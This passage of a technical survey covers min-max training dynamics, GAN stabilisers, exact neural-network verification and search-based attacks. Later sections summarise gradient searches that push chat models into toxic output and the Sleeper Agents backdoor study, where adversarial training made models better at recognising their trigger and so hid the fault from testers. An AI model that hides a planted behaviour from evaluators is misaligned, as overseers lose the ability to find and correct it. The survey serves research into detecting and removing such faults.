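After one update, the squared distance from the equilibrium is $(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$. With $\eta=0.1$, every update multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2). After about 63 updates they have completed a lap and are 37 per cent farther from the equilibrium than at the start. After 1,000 updates they are about 145 times as far away. With $\eta=0.01$ the distance grows by only 3 per cent per lap, but it still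 grows for any positive step size.

If the players alternate, the adversary responds to the learner's new number, $y'=y+\eta x'$, and the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant. Starting from (1, 0) with $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the origin always stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

The average of these alternating iterates does converge. Since each $x$ update subtracts $\eta y$, the sum of the $y$ values equals the total change in $x$ divided by $\eta$, and that change is never much more than 2. After 1,000 updates the average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium, and after 10,000 it is within 0.002. Averaging doesn't help with simultaneous updates, because they spiral outwards. The average of the first 1,000 is about 1.44 from the equilibrium, farther than the starting point.

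Practitioners also use a moving average, in which each update ends partway between the old point and the new one. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, point out that this is equivalent to taking a smaller step, so it only slows the spiral. Lookahead instead makes several updates and then moves partway back to where they began. In the game $xy$, five simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the equilibrium by 1.025, but moving halfway back to the starting point reduces the overall factor to 0.981. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) proves that lookahead makes simultaneous updates converge on bilinear games in general.

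### Looking one step ahead

The outward spiral arises because each player uses the gradient at the point it is leaving. The proximal point method uses the gradient at the point of arrival:

$$x'=x-\eta y',\qquad y'=y+\eta x' .$$

This is the outward spiral run backwards, so each update divides the distance by 1.005. But $x'$ and $y'$ appear on both sides of the equations, so each update requires solving for them. That takes two lines of algebra in this game, but for neural networks it can take more computation than the training step itself.

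Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, approximates the arrival point with a trial step. The players compute $\bar x=x-\eta y$ and $\bar y=y+\eta x$, return to where they were, and move using the gradients at the trial point:

$$x'=x-\eta\bar y=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta\bar x=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x .$$

The factor $1-\eta^2$ provides the inward pull. Each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$, which is about 0.995 at a step size of 0.1. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the second gradient computation by reusing the gradient from the previous step. It doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, so $x_{k+1}=x_k-2\eta y_k+\eta y_{k-1}$, with the signs reversed for the adversary.

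| Updates in the game $xy$, $\eta=0.1$, starting at distance 1 | Factor per update | Distance after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.005 | 145 |
| Alternating | none | about 1 |
| Average of the alternating iterates | none | at most about 0.02 |
| Proximal point | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.995 | 0.006 |

In *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) showed that both methods closely track the proximal point method on any smooth loss when steps are small. They proved that both converge exponentially fast on bilinear games with a square, invertible matrix, and on games that are strongly convex for the learner and strongly concave for the adversary. The step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in shallow ones. On $xy$, for example,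 extragradient spirals outwards if $\eta$ exceeds 1. At the step size in their extragradient theorem, about 0.35 for $xy$, the distance to the equilibrium halves in 12 updates, but along a second pair of coordinates with a loss of $0.1xy$, halving takes about 1,100.

Training on random batches adds noise to every gradient, which undoes much of the benefit of extragradient. Suppose the gradient error has a typical size of 1. Each extragradient update removes a fraction of about $\eta^2$ of the squared distance to the equilibrium and adds about $\eta^2$ of noise, so the players hover at a distance of about 1. Reducing the step size shrinks both effects equally, so it doesn't bring the players closer. Hsieh and colleagues list variance reduction and special step-size schedules among the remedies. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) averages the iterates,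 which cancels much of the noise, and periodically restarts from the average.

### A faster adversary

Two-time-scale training gives the adversary a larger step size than the learner, or several updates for each of the learner's. In the game $xy$, alternating play still circles, because five adversary updates in a row amount to one update five times as large. Moving faster doesn't give the adversary a steady target, since its best response jumps from one extreme to the other whenever $x$ changes sign.

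A faster adversary helps when the best response exists and changes gradually as the learner changes. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example loss $-x^2+5xy-y^2$. The adversary's best response is $y=2.5x$, which produces a worst-case loss of $5.25x^2$, so the learner should choose $x=0$. If both players use a step of 0.01, simultaneous updates multiply the distance from (0, 0) by about 1.001, so training never settles. If the adversary's step is raised to 0.05, the factor falls to 0.965. In the limit of very small steps, training on this loss converges whenever the adversary is faster than the learner.

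The learner can also anticipate the adversary's response instead of waiting for it. In Stackelberg dynamics, it follows the slope of the loss with the response included:

$$\nabla_x f-\nabla^2_{xy}f\,(\nabla^2_{yy}f)^{-1}\,\nabla_y f .$$

For the loss above this equals $10.5x$ whatever the adversary is currently doing, which is the slope of $5.25x^2$. The formula needs the matrix $\nabla^2_{yy}f$ to be invertible. In the game $xy$ this matrix is zero, so it has no inverse. For a neural adversary the matrix has as many rows as the adversary has weights, so practical versions have to approximate the inverse. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) handles the non-invertible case by combining two speeds with extragradient, because using two speeds alone does not converge to some of the solutions there.

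### Penalties on the players

A more direct way to create an inward pull is to write it into the loss. With a quadratic penalty of weight $\lambda$ on each player, the game becomes

$$xy+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2 .$$

Simultaneous steps now give $x'=(1-\eta\lambda)x-\eta y$ and $y'=(1-\eta\lambda)y+\eta x$. With $\lambda=\eta=0.1$, this is exactly the extragradient update, with the same factor of 0.995. The players also converge if only the adversary is penalised, provided $\lambda$ is larger than $\eta$. With $\eta$ still at 0.1, the factor is again 0.995 at $\lambda=0.2$, while at $\lambda=0.1$ the players circle.

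The penalty works better under noise than extragradient because its pull is proportional to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a step of 0.01, the same gradient noise leaves the players at a typical distance of 0.23 from the equilibrium. But a penalty moves the solution unless the penalty is smallest at the equilibrium. For the loss $(x-1)(y-1)$, whose equilibrium is (1, 1), penalties of strength 0.1 that pull both players towards zero shift the solution to (1.09, 0.89).

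Work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) has produced a penalty without this drawback. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced a GAN to two numbers, $\theta$ and $\psi$. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its fakes at $\theta$, and the discriminator scores a point $x$ as $\psi x$. Near the equilibrium $\theta=\psi=0$, this is the game $xy$ with a different constant. The discriminator's slope keeps growing until the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. Mescheder and colleagues found that simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium, alternating updates circle it, and two-time-scale updates do not help.

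Their remedy penalises the discriminator's slope with respect to its input $x$:

$$R_1=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2 .$$

In the two-number GAN, both penalties equal $\gamma\psi^2/2$. Once the fakes match the real data, a flat discriminator is optimal, so the penalty doesn't move the equilibrium. For the standard loss, setting $\gamma=1$ removes the rotation near the equilibrium, and training there behaves like ordinary minimisation. The popular WGAN-GP pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0. The discriminator therefore keeps pushing the generator after it has reached the data, and the two-number GAN doesn't converge.

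Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty also makes larger GANs converge if training starts close enough to an equilibrium, the step size is small, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any deviation from the data. Adding Gaussian noise to the real and fake inputs also stabilises the two-number game.

Spectral normalisation also limits the discriminator's slope, by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. This bounds how hard the discriminator can push the generator, but it doesn't pull the slope towards zero. In the game $xy$ with $y$ limited to between −1 and 1, small cycles under alternating updates never reach the limit, so they continue as before.

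### A pull towards a reference policy

When a player chooses a probability distribution over actions, called a policy, the penalty can measure the distance from a fixed reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the reference the magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. If $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$ and $\rho$ the magnet, each player moves to the policy that maximises

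$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The last term keeps the new policy near the current one, as any small step does. The term with $\alpha$ provides the inward pull. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)} .$$

If the game is convex for one player and concave for the other, and the step size satisfies $\eta\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change, then each update shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$. This distance is a KL divergence or, for ordinary vectors, half the squared distance. In the game $xy$, with a magnet at zero and $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, the squared distance falls by a factor of exactly 1.01 per update. A weaker pull makes convergence much slower. With $\alpha=0.01$,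 the largest permitted step also falls to 0.01, and halving the unsquared distance takes about 14,000 updates instead of 140.

The players converge to the solution of the penalised game, which can still be exploited in the original game. Consider a version of the guarding game in which the learner loses 3 when the adversary strikes an unguarded left side and 1 when it strikes an unguarded right side. At the Nash equilibrium, the learner guards the left 75 per cent of the time and the adversary strikes there 25 per cent of the time. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha=0.5$, these figures become 79 and 42 per cent, and exploitability is 0.21. With $\alpha=0.1$, exploitability falls to 0.05. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability stays above zero for any fixed magnet of this kind, and that there is no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent when designers change the magnet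 or lower $\alpha$ during training. Designers who do either to reach the Nash equilibrium therefore lose the convergence guarantee. They also lose it when they train a neural network policy by gradient steps on its weights, because the game is then no longer convex and concave in those weights. Sokota and colleagues nevertheless reduced approximate exploitability with neural policies in two small board games.

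### Where training settles

When a stabiliser works and both players stop moving, the point they reach may not be a Nash equilibrium. With the loss $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the point (0, 0) is stable, but a learner facing a fixed $y=0$ could lower the loss by changing $x$ in either direction. The point is still good for a learner that expects the adversary to respond. At a local minimax point, as Jin and colleagues define it, the adversary is at a local maximum, and the learner cannot lower that maximum by moving slightly while the adversary responds nearby. In idealised settings, and apart from degenerate cases, the stable limit points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points.

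Exploitability can be misleading here. Jin and colleagues show that the loss $\sin(x+y)$ has no Nash equilibrium, not even a local one, because one player or the other can always improve. Exploitability is 2 everywhere, yet every $x$ is optimal for a learner that commits first, since the adversary can raise the loss to 1 for any $x$.

A local minimax point also gives no guarantee about distant inputs. If the adversary stops at a lower peak, as in the two-unit example of the previous section, the learner can reach a stable point without ever training on the worst input.

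Hsieh and colleagues showed that training may not reach any stationary point. Their simplest example adds a tiny term to the bilinear game:

$$xy+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{y^4}{4}\Big).$$

The extra term pushes the adversary outwards when $y$ is small and inwards when it is large. Over a lap the two effects cancel at a radius of $\sqrt{4/3}$, about 1.15, and the players settle into a cycle close to that circle. Extragradient also gets stuck in this cycle if its steps shrink over time, as the theory requires for noisy gradients. Its inward pull is proportional to the square of the step size and the outward push only to the step size, so the push is stronger once the step is smaller than about $\varepsilon$. Hsieh and colleagues proved that the same cycle traps optimistic and alternating methods, including those with several adversary updates per learner update. Good performance on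 $xy$ is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a slightly different game.

In another example from Hsieh and colleagues, a stable solution exists near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and drives away players who approach from outside. Adam, the optimiser most GAN training uses, failed on both examples, as did several methods that use second derivatives. Averaging the iterates made the failure harder to notice, because the average settled at a point where the gradients were not zero. Both games have only two variables, and the paper leaves open whether such cycles occur in large networks. Even so, a flat training curve, or a flat curve of averages, cannot replace a fresh attack on the frozen learner.

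### Hidden convexity in wide networks

The PPAD-hardness results rule out a fast method for every game, unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, so a general guarantee has to assume some structure. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, assume that the loss is simple in the networks' outputs even though it is complicated in their weights. If the learner's network outputs $F$ and the adversary's outputs $G$, the loss must have the form

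$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex and $I_2$ is bilinear. In terms of outputs this is the game $xy$ with a penalty on each player. The question is whether gradient steps on the weights can move the outputs in every direction they need to go.

Two networks trained against each other can converge if the smallest singular value of each network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its weights, stays above zero. Each player's gradient then vanishes only at a best response, which removes the bad local optima. A wide network with random starting weights has this property with high probability, but training could destroy it. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis therefore bound the total distance that the weights travel. The players update alternately, and a measure of the remaining gap to equilibrium falls by a constant factor each time. The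 steps shrink with the gap, so their total length is finite. If the starting gap is small enough, the weights stay in the region where the singular values are above zero, and training converges exponentially fast to a global Nash equilibrium.

The theorem also requires the adversary to use a much larger step size than the learner. The adversary's step size is $1/L$ and the learner's is $\mu^2/(18L^3)$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of the loss and $\mu$ is the adversary's constant in the gap condition. When $L/\mu=10$, the adversary's step size is 1,800 times the learner's.

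Current practice is far from these assumptions. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth units, which excludes ReLU, and the required width grows as $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each. For CIFAR-10, $n^3/d$ is about 40 billion hidden units, before constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires a small initial gap, so it applies only to training that starts fairly near an equilibrium.

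Standard adversarial training on images also has a different structure. The adversary's change passes through the learner's network, so the loss does not split into two separate outputs joined by a bilinear term. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have a second theorem about players who choose inputs, but it applies to networks with fixed random weights, not trained ones. Their work proves that large non-convex games can be tractable and identifies a specific quantity, the smallest singular value, whose collapse would explain a failure.

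### Evidence from generative adversarial networks

GANs are the most heavily studied case of two networks trained against each other, and experiments on them support part of the theory. Mescheder and colleagues compared five training methods on four two-dimensional data sets with six network designs, choosing the best settings for each method. $R_1$ and $R_2$ did slightly better than both unpenalised training and WGAN-GP. On images, unpenalised training soon collapsed to a few kinds of output, while $R_1$ trained stably on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP had also produced good images even though it fails on their two-number game, so failure on a toy game is a poor predictor of image quality.

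These comparisons depend heavily on tuning. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues gave a range of GAN losses the same hyperparameter search budget and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. None was consistently better than the original non-saturating loss. Much of the apparent progress from new losses may have come from tuning.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) gave the local convergence theory a harder test by training small networks on StackedMNIST, a collection with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. Training with $R_1$ alone diverged early, despite its local guarantee, and changing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. The guarantee assumes that training starts near the equilibrium, but a new generator does not start there. Its fakes lie far from the real data, where a penalty on real data does little to restrain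 the discriminator. Every time training diverged, the discriminator's slope on the fakes exploded. Training with $R_1$ and $R_2$ together was stable.

Stability did not make the generator cover all the data. With both penalties, the ordinary loss recovered 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image. Huang and colleagues then replaced it with a relativistic loss, which scores each fake by comparison with a real image:

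$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(D(\text{fake})-D(\text{real})\big)\big],\qquad f(t)=-\ln(1+e^{-t}).$$

With the ordinary loss, the generator can move all its fakes just across a single boundary between real and fake. The relativistic loss compares each fake with a real image, which keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't succeed by copying only a few of them. With both penalties, this loss recovered all 1,000 kinds of image, and the KL divergence from the even spread in the data fell from 0.93 to 0.08. Training with the relativistic loss still diverged without enough regularisation, so the comparison fixed the missing outputs but the penalties were needed to stabilise training.

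Huang and colleagues used the recipe to simplify StyleGAN2, an established face generator. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. After a short training run, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. Without its special features and tricks it scored 12.46, and the new loss improved this only to 11.65. A modern network design then brought the score to 7.05. Fully trained, the resulting model, R3GAN, scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement therefore came from the architecture. The stabilised loss mattered mainly because it let them change the architecture without bringing back the tricks. They did not test R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or the method on large text-to-image systems.

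*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) has since used R3GAN to generate embryo images from limited data, which shows that the recipe is usable elsewhere. But image quality is an easier target than robustness, because FID scores a whole set of outputs and barely changes if a few are very bad, while in adversarial training a single bad input can be the failure that matters.

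## Experiments in which the worst input is already known

When an attack on a frozen learner fails, researchers cannot tell from the result whether the learner is robust or the search is weak. They can directly measure what a search misses only by testing it on problems where they already know a failure exists. They have obtained such problems by computing the worst input exactly on small networks, by trying huge numbers of short texts, and by planting a fault in a model. Gradient attacks missed between a tenth and two fifths of the failures on some small image classifiers, and the text searches of 2023 missed most of the failures they were tested on. In one well-known study, adversarial training left a planted fault in place and made it harder to find.

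### A ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, rewrote ReLU networks in this form. Suppose a unit receives a number $z$ that stays between $l<0$ and $u>0$ for every image in the allowed box. The unit's output $y=\max(0,z)$ is then equivalent to four linear constraints and a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

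$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a).$$

If $a=0$, the first and third constraints force $y$ to be 0. If $a=1$, the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. The rest of the network is linear, so a standard solver can look for an image in the box that gives a wrong label a higher score than the right one.

The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The optimum of this relaxed problem is at least as high as the true maximum, so if it is too low for a misclassification, the image is proven safe. Otherwise the solver picks a unit and solves the relaxed problem twice, once with that unit's $a$ fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1. It discards any branch whose bound is no higher than the value of the best real input found so far, and splits the remaining branches again.

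Take a network that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-0.5)$$

for $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The output is 0 up to $\delta=0$, rises to 0.5 at $\delta=0.5$ and falls back to 0. Gradient ascent that starts below 0 never moves. The relaxed problem has an optimum of 0.75, which the solver reaches by setting the first unit's $a$ to 0.75, a value no real unit can have. So the solver splits on that unit. With $a=0$ the output can't exceed 0. With $a=1$ the bound is 0.5, and the network really does output 0.5 at $\delta=0.5$. One split has found the maximum and proved that nothing is higher.

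In the worst case the solver has to split on every unit, as expected from the NP-completeness results. Tjeng and colleagues avoided most of this work because most units are always active or always inactive within a small box, and such units need no $a$. One of their networks had 4,804 units, and on average only 121 of them could switch when each pixel moved by up to 0.1. For more than 95 per cent of the test images, the solver did not split. It settled all 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in about ten hours on eight processors.

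That is 3.5 seconds per image. Using the solver as the adversary during training would take about 59 hours for one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images, even if every intermediate network were as easy to solve as the finished one. Exact solvers are therefore more useful for checking a finished learner than for training it.

### What gradient attacks miss on small networks

For each test image on five networks, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether any allowed change would make the network misclassify it, then compared the results with what projected gradient descent (PGD) had found. The networks misclassify some images even without a change. The last column excludes these and gives the share of the remaining failures that PGD missed.

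| Network and budget per pixel | Error, unaltered images | Error found by PGD | Exact worst-case error | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Fully connected, trained with PGD, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

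Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by the distance to their nearest failure. PGD from a single random start nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. PGD probably reaches a failure near the edge of the box from only a few starting points, so finding it takes many restarts. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that a network whose failures mostly lie just inside the budget would look robust when tested with PGD but would not be.

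Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the same weakness as a distance. They tested a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 24 units on ten images, with nine wrong labels for each. For each of the 90 combinations, they ran a strong gradient attack to look for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. They then used Reluplex, the exact verifier of Katz and colleagues, to check whether a smaller change would work, and narrowed down the size of the smallest change to within 0.001. Where the verifier finished, the attack's changes were on average within about 12 per cent of the smallest possible. An overshoot of that size matters only when the nearest failure lies just inside the budget, which is where PGD failed in the other experiment.

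The attack did much worse than average in some cases, where the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's best result. In these cases the gradient initially led away from the nearest failure and towards a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the known answer, gradient descent went on to reach it. Moving the image in a random direction first did not help much. Extra restarts are therefore not guaranteed to find the true minimum, even on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

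Carlini and colleagues also used the exact answers to test adversarial training. They retrained the same small network against PGD and compared the 35 combinations that the verifier had solved for both versions. The average distance to the nearest failure rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The attack's results were about as close to the true minimum after retraining as before, so retraining had not merely made the attack less effective. These exact distances are stronger evidence of improvement than any number of failed attacks. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest failure moved closer, by 13 per cent on average.

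These numbers come from the problems that the verifiers could solve, which may not be typical. Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 combinations on the ordinary network, against 81 on the retrained one. The convolutional networks in the table had been trained to minimise an upper bound on their worst-case loss. Tjeng and colleagues trained another network of the same design against PGD instead. Verifying it took 136 seconds per image rather than 3.5, and the solver could only narrow the worst-case error at a budget of 0.1 to between 4.21 and 7.21 per cent. PGD had found an error of 4.10 per cent, so it may have missed very few of the errors or nearly half of them.

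Designers can make a network easier to check by setting many of its weights to zero. On another digit classifier, the solver ran out of time on 16 per cent of images. That share fell to 3 per cent after Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent of the first layer's weights and a quarter of the second layer's to zero. The error on unaltered images barely changed, from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent.

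### How large a network exact methods can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, and an annual competition tracks their progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, often a minute or two. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with bounds on each layer's outputs, which it computes quickly on graphics processors.

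The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, but its 18 problems include some in which only one pixel may change. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a network's inclusion does not mean that a tool solved its problems. Image classifiers for small colour photographs, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, are more typical of the upper range. The two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters each and a budget of one colour step out of 255.

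Kaulen's test on six convolutional networks gives a better idea of the limit. All six had received training meant to make them certifiably robust, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of the 60,000 images, and on 14 per cent for the hardest network. No network in the competition is close in size to a language model with billions of parameters.

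The competition also allows a comparison with plain gradient search. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool that runs PGD and then tries a quick proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner. The 15 per cent shortfall is only a rough measure of how often PGD misses counterexamples, because the simple tool took part in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, and several benchmark designers had removed problems that PGD could solve.

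Verifiers can be wrong, so some benchmarks use problems whose answers are known in advance. One turns 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks, much as the hardness proofs do, and its designer knows which 50 have a solution. Another contains planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. Across the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Rounding is another source of doubt, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. Ladner and colleagues mention a long-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can check.

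### Text tasks with a guaranteed solution

No exact verifier can handle a chat model, but for short texts, brute force can show that an answer exists. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They put a very large number of different short token sequences in front of a fragment of text and recorded which token the model produced next. After the word "Barack", the model almost always continues with "Obama", but if an opening bracket comes shortly before the name, it may close the bracket instead. The team chose rare continuations of this kind that appear after only about one sequence in a million.

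An automated search then had to find any sequence that produced the rare token. The adversary controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and Carlini's team already knew from brute force that a solution existed. They tested two of the leading search methods of the time. ARCA changes one token at a time and uses gradients to choose promising replacements. GBDA uses gradient steps to adjust a probability distribution over tokens, then samples text from it.

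| Tokens the search may use | ARCA solved | GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Three million random guesses would solve about 95 per cent of these tasks, so guessing is slow but far more reliable than either search.

In the same work, the team also used both searches to make chat models produce toxic words, with 30 tokens under the adversary's control. ARCA succeeded up to 61 per cent of the time against LLaMA, a model without safety training, but at most 8 per cent of the time against Vicuna, a version trained to avoid harmful output. The brute-force tests weaken the evidence that safety training made Vicuna robust, because a search that solves only 11 per cent of solvable tasks would have a low success rate even if every toxic target were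 reachable. The two sets of tasks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, though GPT-2 should be the easier target.

Carlini and colleagues had a second reason to blame the search. They used PGD on the pixels to attack four open models that accept images as well as text, including Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, both built on Vicuna, and obtained toxic output every time. Pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts, so the adversary can follow a gradient. The image attacks prove that some internal inputs lead the language model to harmful output, but not that any text produces those inputs. The team conjectured that better text searches would succeed.

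The conjecture soon proved true for Vicuna. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient, a search that evaluates many candidate token swaps at each step, and it broke Vicuna on most of the harmful requests they tried. Later searches are therefore better at attacking at least some chat models. But their success rates against chat models don't show how much they still miss, because when a search fails, there may have been no successful input to find. Only a pass rate on tasks with known solutions would measure this.

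Brute-force tests can contain only solutions common enough for brute force to find, which here means about one in a million. No such test will include a failure that occurs once in $10^{15}$ texts. A poor score is therefore more informative than a good one, because a search that passes every test might still miss failures that rare.

### Planted faults and adversarial training

A third way to know the worst input is to plant the fault deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated another. A second kind of fault responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. Such a fault is called a backdoor, and the condition that sets it off is the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger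 raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the faults with ordinary safety training, as a developer who did not know about them might. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of the three reliably removed the faults. After adversarial training, some models recognised the trigger better and were less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen an improvement, even though the worst-case behaviour remained.

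A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has ten yes-or-no features and the planted trigger is the presence of all ten. The model has learned the trigger imprecisely and misbehaves whenever at least six features are present. An adversary that guesses features at random finds a failure 38 per cent of the time. The model is then trained on those failures, with good behaviour as the correct answer for each. It can learn either to stop misbehaving altogether or to misbehave only when all ten features are present. As long as the adversary never produces the exact trigger, both solutions fit the training data perfectly.

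If the learner ends up with the narrower rule, it still misbehaves on the trigger itself, but random guesses find a failure only about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a test with 100 random prompts has a 91 per cent chance of finding none. With 40 features instead of ten, a random guess would hit the trigger about once in a trillion attempts. The adversary's wrong guesses have served as examples of what the trigger is not. In min-max terms, the loss that the adversary can find has fallen, but the true maximum has not changed. The toy model does not show which of the two solutions a real network will learn. That presumably depends on how firmly the behaviour was planted and how close the adversary's guesses come to the trigger.

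This result is important, but the evidence for it is limited. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes models that learned to recognise their triggers better and warns of a false impression of safety, but it cites the same experiment. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists whether the finding replicates and how far it generalises as an open problem. Until these questions are answered, the safest reading is that adversarial training can make a model better at recognising its backdoor trigger, but there is no estimate of how often this happens.

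More recent work suggests that backdoors are not always so persistent. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence that does not require finding the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, which may displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the second backdoor. In 115 experiments on fine-tuned agents, the first step erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and the second step removed almost all the rest. The first step erased only about 36 per cent of backdoors planted in groups of up to four, but when the defender removed one known member of a group, the others usually disappeared too (52 of 60).

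These results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because in these experiments no adversary searched for failures, and the models and planting methods were different. But they are evidence against the idea that a backdoor, once learned, survives any later training. If a search misses the trigger, training on what it finds can only teach the model on which inputs not to misbehave. The displacement method seems instead to act on something that the known and unknown backdoors share.

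Planted faults may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Whoever plants a fault picks a clear-cut trigger and trains the model on examples with and without it, which teaches the model a precise condition. A fault that arises by accident, without such training, might respond to a wide and blurred range of inputs. An ordinary search would then find it more easily, and training on near misses might well remove it. It might also depend on a situation that no designer thought of testing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that *Sleeper Agents* gives no evidence on how often deployed models develop hidden faults by themselves.

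AISI asks researchers to narrow this gap by building faulty models in as many ways as possible, including poisoned data, reinforcement learning, adversarial prompts and direct changes to a model's internal activations. It also asks for more realistic accounts of how a model would develop a hidden fault. If adversarial training made the trigger more precise in models built in all these ways, it would be hard to attribute the effect to how the faults were planted.

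## Training experiments with image classifiers

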